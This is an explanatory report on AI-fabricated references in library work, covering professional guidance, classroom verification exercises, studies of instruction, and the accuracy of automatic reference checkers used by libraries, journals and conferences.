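The American Library Association's council approved *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* on 28 June 2026, according to American Libraries' *Council II* (2026). The guidance recommends that librarians use the reference interview to help people understand the limits of AI tools, compare the output with trusted sources and verify claims. It also warns against shaming people, whether they use AI, have to use it or try to avoid it.

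The association recommends that libraries forbid staff from entering reference interactions into an AI system unless the library has formally approved the system for that use. A librarian who pasted a patron's email into a chatbot to ask whether the sources were real would break this rule in many libraries. Copying only the reference would reveal less, although even a title can be sensitive if it concerns an illness or a court case. The association offers no procedure for handling requests for works that do not exist.

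The most detailed statement of what university library staff should know is *AI Competencies for Academic Library Workers* (2025), published by the Association of College and Research Libraries (ACRL), a division of the same association. Its four categories cover ethics, knowledge, evaluation and use. The competencies include understanding that generative models produce output from patterns and probabilities rather than stored data, that retrieval can make answers easier to verify, and that tools for detecting AI-written text are not completely accurate. The last point matters to anyone inclined to judge from its style whether a patron's email was written by AI.

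The list never mentions fabricated references. The task force that wrote it left out specific products and job functions so it would stay current longer, and expects libraries to adapt it. But a librarian could have every competency on the list without knowing how to check a DOI or recognise a placeholder record in Google Scholar.

Librarians should teach patrons the point about stored data too. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that many students described AI as a research engine that makes something up when it cannot find the answer in its "database". A student who believes this may assume that a reference with a plausible journal and page range must have come from the database. Some library advice comes close to the same mistake. On a help page for Quinnipiac University in Connecticut, Adriani explains that an AI tool will invent something instead of telling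 users that it can't find what they asked for. This fairly describes what users experience, but a model relying only on its training does not search for anything.

SDSU Library avoids this mistake by telling students that a hallucination is not a malfunction, because a language model creates new content from patterns. It adds that there is no evidence that better questions can solve the problem. That is right if "solve" means "eliminate", but it would help students to know that narrow topics and recent publications are riskier.

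### Methods of checking

Librarians have long taught lateral reading, which means leaving a web page to find out what other sources report about it and its publisher. With a chatbot's answer there is often no publisher to investigate. The University of Nevada, Reno Libraries therefore advise students to ask "who can verify this information?" rather than who is behind it. They suggest a quick search on Google or Wikipedia when little depends on a claim, and government websites, trusted news or research databases when more does.

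Comparing sources works better for checking claims than for checking references. If several independent sources report the same population figure for a town, the figure is probably right, but several web pages can mention an article that does not exist. A student checking a reference has to find the work itself or a record from someone who holds or published it.

A lesson plan on Project CORA, a website where librarians share assignments, turns this into an exercise. Students look up each reference in an index and put it into one of three groups:

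- *Found and matches*: the authors, year and place of publication agree with the record.
- *Found but differs*: the work is real, but some details are wrong. The student corrects them from the record.
- *Not found*: the DOI leads nowhere and no database has the title. The student tries another database or the journal's own site before drawing any conclusion.

The second group consists of corrupted references and the third of unmatched ones. The plan warns that "not found" does not automatically mean fabricated. If an entry looks complete and has a plausible identifier but cannot be found anywhere, the student should treat it as unusable until someone locates the source. This rule is sensible for a bibliography because the student can leave the work out without deciding whether it exists.

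None of the three groups shows whether the cited work supports the claim. Adriani advises users to find and read the full text of everything they intend to cite, which catches unsupported citations as well as invented works. Reading the full text would be a poor condition for an interlibrary loan, though, because people usually request one when they can't get the full text.

Librarians have traditionally told students to prefer Google Scholar to an ordinary web search because it covers scholarly work. A student who follows that advice may take a placeholder record as proof that an invented article exists, so Tay argues that librarians should now teach what these records are and how to handle them.

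A short lesson can teach students to recognise the "[CITATION]" label and filter such records out of their results. Tay advises students who need the work to confirm it in several authoritative sources, even if the record shows many citations or some that appear to predate ChatGPT. Some placeholders stand for real works, so the lesson shouldn't present them all as invented. In its 2026 draft, AskAway tells staff to search Google Scholar for a suspicious article but doesn't mention placeholders, so librarians may need the lesson too.

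Students also need to know that finding a work does not make it reliable. Ball points out that many students treat a work's inclusion in the library catalogue as an endorsement because librarians have taught them to expect credible material there. After her student chose the machine-written article, she wonders whether librarians should talk about databases differently.

Instructors often begin with a demonstration. Oregon State University's *Exploring ChatGPT with Undergraduate Students* describes a class session in which students who had already researched a topic in depth all used the same ChatGPT prompt. Those who did not want an account could ask the instructors to run the prompt for them. Because the students already knew some of the real literature, they could compare the chatbot's references with it.

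The University of New Mexico's *Citation Test* adds a second step, in which students tell the chatbot to verify each reference and explain how it did so. According to the exercise, AI tools are getting better at avoiding fabrications when users ask them to verify sources. But if the chatbot has not run a search, its explanation may be as unreliable as the reference.

*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) teaches students to check every reference that a general chatbot writes from memory, but only a 25% sample when a tool such as Elicit extracts information from papers it has retrieved. Sampling saves time but catches only about a quarter of the errors, so it is better for deciding whether to trust the rest than for correcting a bibliography.

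### Evidence that instruction works

*Fake It ‘Til You Make It*, a study from the University of Michigan Library, comes closest to measuring whether students check references after a librarian teaches them how. It describes an assignment in two chemistry courses. Students attended a library lecture on invented references and how to verify them, wrote an essay with a chatbot's help, and had to check every reference the chatbot suggested. They also presented their work in class and submitted the AI-assisted drafts.

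Of the 456 references the chatbots generated, 47% contained at least one invented element, typically a wrong year, issue or volume. Many of these were therefore probably corrupted references to real papers. Only 58% of the references that students confirmed as authentic were relevant to the essay. Students often spent more than an hour checking and rewriting, but 49% of their final essays still contained fabricated references.

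That sounds like a failure, but the study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many essays would have contained such references without the lecture. The 49% also counts essays rather than references. If each essay had ten references and the errors were independent, it would take only 6.5% of the references to be fabricated for 49% of essays to contain at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.065)¹⁰ ≈ 0.49

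The students could therefore have removed most of the fabricated references and still produced this result. But the result does show that telling students to check every reference, and giving them a method, did not get all of them to do it. The library concludes that courses need checkpoints where an instructor can see and grade the verification.

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, did have a comparison group but studied younger students and a different skill. At a French middle school, 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. Two days later, they and 40 pupils who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

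Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the inadequate prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also varied more with the quality of the prompt. They scored an average of 11.4 out of 20 on the problems, and the other group averaged 10.3.

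The workshop may have worked partly by making pupils more suspicious in general. The workshop group also accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts (74.4% against 79.2%), and the difference between the workshop's effects on good and bad prompts was not statistically significant. The school assigned whole classes by timetable, not individual pupils at random. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, which could have made the remaining group more diligent on average. Clerc and colleagues did not test whether pupils checked facts against outside sources, which is the most important limitation for libraries. They also cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru, which, according to its title, found that a short intervention did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect advice from ChatGPT.

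Gogovi's course at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania lasted 13 weeks and dealt directly with invented references. On a scale from one to five, students' average confidence in detecting hallucinations rose from 2.88 to 4.08, and their rating of their own ability to verify AI output rose from 3.08 to 4.08. Only 26 students completed both surveys, and there was no comparison group, as Gogovi acknowledges. The larger problem is that the surveys measured confidence, which can rise without students getting better at finding invented articles.

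Clerc and colleagues give a reason to distrust such ratings. Their pupils' questionnaire answers about AI did not predict how they behaved with the chatbot and had almost no correlation with their scores (0.01). Gogovi similarly noticed that when students had to describe, without AI, how they had done their research, those who had let AI manage the process sometimes described their own verification steps inaccurately.

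Other evaluations are weaker still. dhicks (2023), in *Fact checking ChatGPT*, had students look up a chatbot's references, record the results in a spreadsheet and write briefly about the session. Many wrote that they no longer trusted ChatGPT as a source of information. The instructor considered this healthy scepticism, but it could equally be blanket distrust. *Retracting ChatGPT* describes an exercise with a video and a worksheet, in which 66 students judged whether a sample of ChatGPT's references were complete. Completeness is a poor guide to whether a work exists, as the invented Schleider article shows.

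No study appears to have tested whether students who learned to check references judge them more accurately than similar students who did not. An instructor with several sections of the same course could run one by choosing at random which sections get the lesson first. A few weeks later, every student would receive the same 20 references, including some invented articles, some real ones cited with wrong details and a few real reports that no index covers. The instructor would count how many fabrications each student accepted and how many real works the student rejected, and record how long the checking took.

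## Checking references automatically and at scale

Checking a bibliography by hand is slow, as the Michigan chemistry students found, but software can look up the references in seconds. Researchers released several reference checkers in 2026, and publishers and conferences now run them on submissions. The checkers find many fabricated references but also flag real ones, so people have to determine which flagged references are fabricated.

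### From a bibliography to a list of suspects

Xu and colleagues built a checker called CiteVerifier for their audit of conference papers. Most other checkers follow roughly the same steps:

1. *Parse the reference.* A program called GROBID reads the PDF and splits each entry into authors, title, year and other fields.
2. *Search several sources.* CiteVerifier looks for the title in its own store of earlier results, then in DBLP (an index of computer science) and Google Scholar, and finally on the open web.
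3. *Score the closest match.* It compares the title with each record it finds and keeps the highest similarity.
4. *Classify.* It accepts the reference if the similarity is above 0.9. If nothing matches, a language model reads the entry again, in case GROBID split it wrongly, and the search repeats.
5. *Send the rest to a person.* Staff search by hand for whatever is still unmatched.

A mistake in the first step can cause errors in all the later ones. If GROBID attaches the journal's name to the title, the program searches for a title that doesn't exist. In the second step, each extra source includes some real works that the others lack, but it also gives a fabricated reference another chance to match, since Google Scholar's placeholders and the web both contain invented titles.

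### Scoring a match

CiteVerifier measures similarity by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, which describes another free checker, gives the usual formula:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes) / (length of the longer title)

A cut-off of 0.9 allows up to nine changes in a 100-character title. Xu and colleagues found that 50.3% of chatbot-generated references scored 0.9 or less, compared with 0.4% of references in real papers, where the low scores came mostly from typing errors and badly extracted text. The researchers used the same cut-off to decide which chatbot references were fabricated, so the 50.3% is not a detection rate. The scores of the chatbot references also rose gradually, with no clear gap between real and invented titles, so a different cut-off would have reclassified some of them.

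Naser's score, by contrast, compares titles word by word and also counts the authors and year:

score = 60 × *J* + 20 × *A* + 20 × *Y*

Here *J* is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. *A* and *Y* measure how well the authors and year agree, from 0 to 1. Naser calls a match "confirmed" if it scores 80 or above, the strict cut-off, and "probable" if it scores from 65 to 79.

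The invented Schleider article shows how a fabrication could pass. If "single-session" counts as one word, its title shares six of 12 distinct words with the real article that Schleider and three colleagues published in 2020. If a chatbot had also copied that article's authors and year, the reference would score 60 × 0.5 + 20 + 20 = 70, a probable match. CiteVerifier would flag it, because the shared words are in a different order and many characters would have to change to turn one title into the other.

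Both rules accept a reference with a real title and invented authors. CiteVerifier ignores the authors, and Naser's score gives such a reference 60 points for the title and 20 for the year, just enough for a confirmed match. This error is common. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero, which sells AI detection software, has found real papers cited with about five authors who do not exist.

CheckIfExist gives authors more weight. When the title matches closely but the authors do not, its formula is

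confidence = title similarity − 0.5 × (100 − author similarity)

A reference with a real title but entirely invented authors scores 100 − 50 = 50, and the program reports that a work exists only if the score is above 50. It also deducts 10 to 20 points from its confidence for each suspect name. However, the published algorithm adds ten points when three indexes list at least two of the same authors, even if the reference names different people, and this bonus could raise the score above 50.

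Whether a checker should flag a reference with a real title but the wrong authors depends on the user. A journal editor should want to know, because the reference credits people who did not write the paper. An interlibrary loan department can find the work by its title and would gain little from a warning that it may not exist. A verdict of "real" or "fake" doesn't suit either user very well. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes a checker that sorts references into three classes of severity, so users can treat corrupted references differently from fabricated ones.

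### The work after the flag

Of the 2,530 references that CiteVerifier flagged, 1,301 turned out to be real works, 490 were websites, software repositories and other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. Sixteen people took a month to check the flagged references, including a second check of every one. If they all worked full time, for 20 eight-hour days, they spent about an hour on each flagged reference, or three and a half hours for each invalid one. They may have worked fewer hours, so the true figures may be lower.

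The automatic part is cheap by comparison. Russinovich and colleagues report that their program, RefChecker, cost about $0.04 per paper when scanning one conference's papers. At that price, scanning all 56,381 papers in the audit by Xu and colleagues would cost about $2,300.

Staff time also limits how well anyone can measure what a checker misses. Xu and colleagues examined 400 of the references that CiteVerifier had accepted and found none invalid. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%, or some 16,000 of the 2.2 million references, so it doesn't rule out that the program missed far more invalid references than it found.

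The largest screening of submissions described so far was for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference. According to Naddaf and Quill, GPTZero checked more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000, or about 1.3%, for people to examine. About 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references. In a retrospective on the review process, ICLR (2026) acknowledges a "significant false positive rate". For example, some authors had translated a cited paper's title into English. Area chairs checked the flags, and the programme chairs then rechecked them all. At least three people looked at each affected paper before the chairs rejected it, and authors could appeal.

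The programme chairs declined to tell *Nature* how many papers they rejected, so outsiders can't calculate how often the flags were right. An earlier test gives a rough idea. In December 2025, GPTZero scanned 300 ICLR submissions and flagged 90. People confirmed at least one fabricated reference in 50 of those, or 56%.

Journal publishers are less specific. Frontiers told Naddaf and Quill that its own software finds possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts. This figure includes irrelevant and retracted sources, and some flags are unjustified. IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's tool to screen submissions to all the journals it owns. Chris Graf, research integrity director at Springer Nature, told Retraction Watch that detecting invented references is "more complex than it may at first appear". Alison Johnston, the political science editor, uses plagiarism software to choose which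 references to look up by hand. The software compares each submission's references with published bibliographies and shows her the unusual or partial matches.

A flagged reference can get a paper rejected even after it has passed peer review. In 2026 the chairs of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) ran an automatic check on the final versions of accepted papers, confirmed the flags by hand and rejected more than 100 papers. ACL says the papers have to go through the normal resubmission process. EMNLP, another conference in the field, now has GPTZero check every reference in every submission. Senior committee members examine the flags, but one unverifiable reference may be enough for rejection, and all the paper's authors may be barred from the 2026 and 2027 conferences. EACL has adopted a similar policy for 2027.

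Without the human check, such a rule would punish many innocent authors. Suppose a paper has 50 real references and the software wrongly flags each with a probability of 0.4%, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.004)⁵⁰ ≈ 18%

"Unverifiable" is also a looser standard than "fabricated". Denny and colleagues called a reference hallucinated only if repeated searches had failed and they could also show that some of its details were false. The conferences' standard is fairer if the chairs first ask the author for a copy, since someone who used an obscure report can usually produce one. Even then, the standard may discourage authors from citing works that are hard to find online.

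### False alarms in a direct comparison

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found 71 sound and 33 with problems, including wrong titles, authors and DOIs, and works nobody could find.

| Checker | Problem references caught, out of 33 | Sound references flagged, out of 71 | Share of flags that were right |
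|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) | 47% |

HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than problematic ones, so its flags were not useful in this test. Its developer designed it for papers in one conference's format, which may explain the result. The other four tools did better than chance, but about half of their flags were wrong.

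These false alarm rates are far higher than the 0.4% from Xu and colleagues. Badalova and Mayr blame badly extracted references, gaps in the indexes and sensitivity to formatting, among other things. With only three documents, a single badly parsed one could account for much of the difference. CiteVerifier's task was also easier, because the indexes it searched cover AI and computer security papers unusually well.

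Many developers publish only the share of fabrications that their software catches. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that a checker flagged 94 of 100 known fabrications from a conference, mostly because the authors did not match. The test contained no valid references, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100. The paper acknowledges this and lists a balanced test as the most important next step. *CiteAudit* (2026) provides a set of human-checked references, which could make such tests easier to compare.

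### The same checker in two places

How far to trust a flag depends on what share of the references are fabricated, as with a librarian's failed search. The table gives illustrative results for 1,000 references. The first four rows assume the software catches every fabrication, and the last uses the rates that Badalova and Mayr measured for CheckIfExist.

| Illustrative setting | Fabricated | False alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
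|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 1 | 0.4% | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Loan requests, many fabricated | 300 | 0.4% | 300 | 3 | 99% |
| Loan requests, many fabricated | 300 | 10% | 300 | 70 | 81% |
| Loan requests, few fabricated | 50 | 10% | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| Loan requests, few fabricated, CheckIfExist | 50 | 48% | 47 | 455 | 9% |

When a very accurate checker flags a reference in a published paper as fabricated, it is wrong four times out of five, because few references in published papers are fabricated. If 30% of a library's requests were for invented works, the same checker's flags would be right 99% of the time.

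Neither of those assumptions fits an ordinary library. Patrons use interlibrary loan for things they could not get elsewhere, such as old articles, theses and reports from small organisations, and indexes are likely to miss many of these. A false alarm rate of 10% is therefore more realistic than 0.4%, though it is a guess. A fabrication rate of 30% is far too high for most libraries, since the medical libraries that use DOCLINE filled about 93% of their requests. If 5% of requests were fabricated and 10% of the real ones were flagged, about two flags in three would be wrong.

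A library could fairly easily estimate how often a checker wrongly flags real works in its own requests. Staff would run the checker on a few hundred requests they had filled, since those were all for real works, and count how many it flagged. Works in filled requests are easier to find than those in unfilled ones, so the result would be a minimum.

### Agreement, repetition and style

Some methods need no index. Naser found that real references tend to recur when people ask several models the same question, while invented ones vary. By the strict rule, 16.5% of the titles that only one model cited matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those that two models cited and 95.6% of those that three or more did. When people asked the same model three times, 28.6% of the titles that came up once matched, compared with 88.9% of those that came up at least twice.

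Those figures probably make the method look better than it is. A slightly misquoted title counts as a new title that only one model cited, even if the work is real. Some of the agreement may also come from copying, if the comparison includes the answers that models chose from Naser's lists of real papers. Models from the same company are also not independent of each other, and GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared far more titles than most pairs did.

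The bigger difficulty for libraries is that chatbots agree more often on famous works. The real papers that the models cited had a median of roughly 360 to 1,100 citations, depending on the model, while Naser puts the typical figure in those fields at 50 to 100. Keeping only the titles on which three chatbots agree could be reasonable for a short introductory reading list, but a librarian who applied that rule to loan requests would reject many of the obscure works that patrons need help to find.

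Naser also trained a classifier that judges a reference by its appearance alone. It uses 27 features, such as the number of authors, the length of the title and whether the entry contains "et al.", which appeared in 22% of the real references but only 5% of the fabricated ones. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a random fabricated reference as more suspicious than a random real one, was 0.876, where guessing would give 0.5. On references from models not used in training, the average AUC fell to 0.834, and for Kimi K2.5 it was only 0.672.

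Even those results overstate how well the classifier recognises invented works. Naser trained it with the strict cut-off, and more than half of the references labelled as hallucinated had scored between 65 and 79, the range in which nearly all the sampled references were real. The classifier therefore learned partly to recognise careless references to real works. It may also wrongly flag real books with one author, since short author lists were one of its main signals. Naser suggests running the classifier first to save 40% to 60% of index lookups, but lookups cost almost nothing. The main burden is the time people spend checking flagged references, which a less accurate first step would not reduce.

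Asking chatbots to judge references worked even worse in 2025. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 entries, half of them valid, and the average accuracy was 38%. Only Baidu's ERNIE scored above 50%, and it called all the invalid entries invalid but also 44 of the 50 valid ones. Guessing should give about 50%, so the lower average suggests that the entries were unusually misleading or that the researchers counted unusable answers as mistakes. The models probably lacked their companies' own search tools, and much stronger models are now available, so the experiment is a poor guide to what a chatbot with search can do today.

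ICLR has used detectors of AI-written prose to select papers for closer human reading, but Badalova and Mayr point out that these detectors don't look up references. A careful author can use a chatbot to polish an article whose references are all real.

### Books, archives and other languages

The indexes behind most checkers cover recent English-language journal articles best. Badalova and Mayr compared five programs, none of which lists WorldCat, the main check for books, among its sources. According to Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), HalluCiteChecker runs in seconds on a laptop without an internet connection, which protects confidential manuscripts. However, it relies on stored copies of three collections that mostly cover computer science, physics and mathematics, so it would fail to find nearly everything that a history student requests.

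Even articles with DOIs can be hard to check automatically. Rao and Callison-Burch used software to fetch the official records of real papers from publishers' pages. It returned a usable record for over 95% of the versions of papers in materials science and quantum computing, but for only 49% in medicine, where many articles are behind paywalls. Zhao and colleagues report that their method covers some fields poorly because authors in those fields leave titles out of references, so a program that searches by title can't look them up.

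The scoring formulas fail when a title has been translated. If someone cites Hlava's 1887 article as "About dysentery", the title has almost no letters in common with "O úplavici", so a checker would give it a very low score. Naddaf and Quill had similar trouble checking references by hand, and the 13 publications they could not classify included some that cited regional journals in other languages. Users of those journals would get more false alarms than people who read only English, so a library that serves many such users should measure its false alarm rate for each language separately.

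An ordinary checker is useless for archival records. No general index lists individual letters and case files, so the checker would flag all of them, real or invented. An archive could build a simpler check from its own inventory, with a request form that flags any box number higher than the last one in the series. That would catch some invented references and some typing errors, but not an invented letter in a box that exists. Staff would also have to keep the inventory current, or the form would flag newly arrived material.

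### Existence and support

All of these checkers test whether a work exists or whether its details are right, but not whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Zhao and colleagues consider unsupported citations more common than fabricated ones, harder to detect and still without a reliable solution. A program can look for a fabricated reference with only the entry and an index, but to look for an unsupported citation it needs the full text of the source, has to work out exactly which claim the author meant to support, and then has to make a judgement on which two experts might disagree.

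Automatic correction can replace an invented reference with a real but unsuitable one. CheckIfExist offers users a clean version of each reference, taken from the closest record in an index. This helps if the original had a wrong page number. But if an author has cited the invented Schleider article and accepts the 2020 article as its correction, the bibliography now contains a real work that will pass every checker, even though the author has not read it and it may not support the claim. A safer program would offer a correction only when the match is nearly exact, and would otherwise tell the author to open the source.

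### Where to put the check

Abbonato describes fabricated references as a market failure. A chatbot can write one with almost no effort, which saves the author time, but readers, reviewers and editors then have to verify it. Libraries do some of this checking too. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 91.5% of the 94 researchers held authors primarily responsible for the accuracy of references, and only 2.1% named the developers of AI tools. In the same survey, 70.2% strongly supported automatic checks in submission systems. These answers are compatible, since an author can be responsible for an error and still benefit from a system that catches it.

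The best place to check a reference is inside the chatbot, before anyone copies it. One lookup there can spare a student, a librarian and an editor from each searching for the same nonexistent article, and the company that profits from the answer pays for the lookup. Xu and colleagues recommend that chatbots tell the user when they cannot find a source. A tool that draws on a closed collection can go further and insert only references stored there.

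Rao and Callison-Burch tested a check of this kind on three chatbots with web search. After the chatbot wrote a reference, separate software fetched the official record, and the chatbot revised its answer. The share of entirely correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revision introduced new errors at a rate of 0.8%, compared with 4.8% when the chatbot searched and revised in a single step. Because the test used only real papers, it does not show how well the check would stop invented ones. A check like this also cannot help people who use a model without it, including one they have downloaded to their own computer.

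A journal's submission system is the next best place to check references. The editor can question the author and, as Glynn proposes, ask for copies of the sources. Each fabrication the journal removes also spares every later reader from looking for it, including those who would have asked a library. But editors and reviewers, who are often unpaid, have to examine the flags. Journals could shift some of that work to authors by showing them the results before they submit and asking for a link or a scanned title page for each unmatched reference.

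A check on a library's request form comes late, when the patron may already have based an essay on the reference. But it is the only one of the three checks that also catches invented works from newspapers, old articles and chatbots with no check of their own. It can skip the step in which PDF checkers make many of their mistakes, because patrons usually enter the title, author and year in separate boxes.

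In such a form, a flag should determine what staff do next but never trigger an automatic refusal. If the software finds an exact match, it can fill in the DOI and correct the details, which speeds up requests for real works. If it finds nothing, the form can add a question about where the patron saw the reference and pass the request to a librarian. If 5% of requests are fabricated and the software wrongly flags 10% of real ones, staff would need to check 145 requests in 1,000. That would save a lot of work at a library like RPI's, where staff verify every citation. A library that now investigates only problem cases might gain nothing, because its staff would also have to investigate 95 false alarms. With CheckIfExist's measured error rates, staff would have to check about 500 of the 1,000 requests, so the form would hardly be worth having.

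No library appears to have published results from a request form with a built-in check. *HalluCheck* (Watson and Sota, 2025), a talk given at the University of Mississippi in December 2025, presented the closest thing to a library's own tool. Alex Watson had analysed the university's suspected fabrications in 2023. The record of the talk gives no error rates and does not indicate whether staff use the program for loan requests. In France, Cabanac and the national research agency CNRS have developed bibCheck, which tests whether a reference matches an existing or retracted work, but it is for the agency's scientists rather than library patrons.

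At some libraries, librarians check doubtful references themselves instead of relying on software. Illinois Tech's *Suspect a Citation or Reference May Be Fictional?* (2023) invited faculty and staff to email such references to its librarians, who would also check whether a dead link had ever worked. A librarian can try a translated title or recognise a report that no index lists, which current automatic checkers do badly. But someone has to suspect a reference first, and every search takes up librarians' time.
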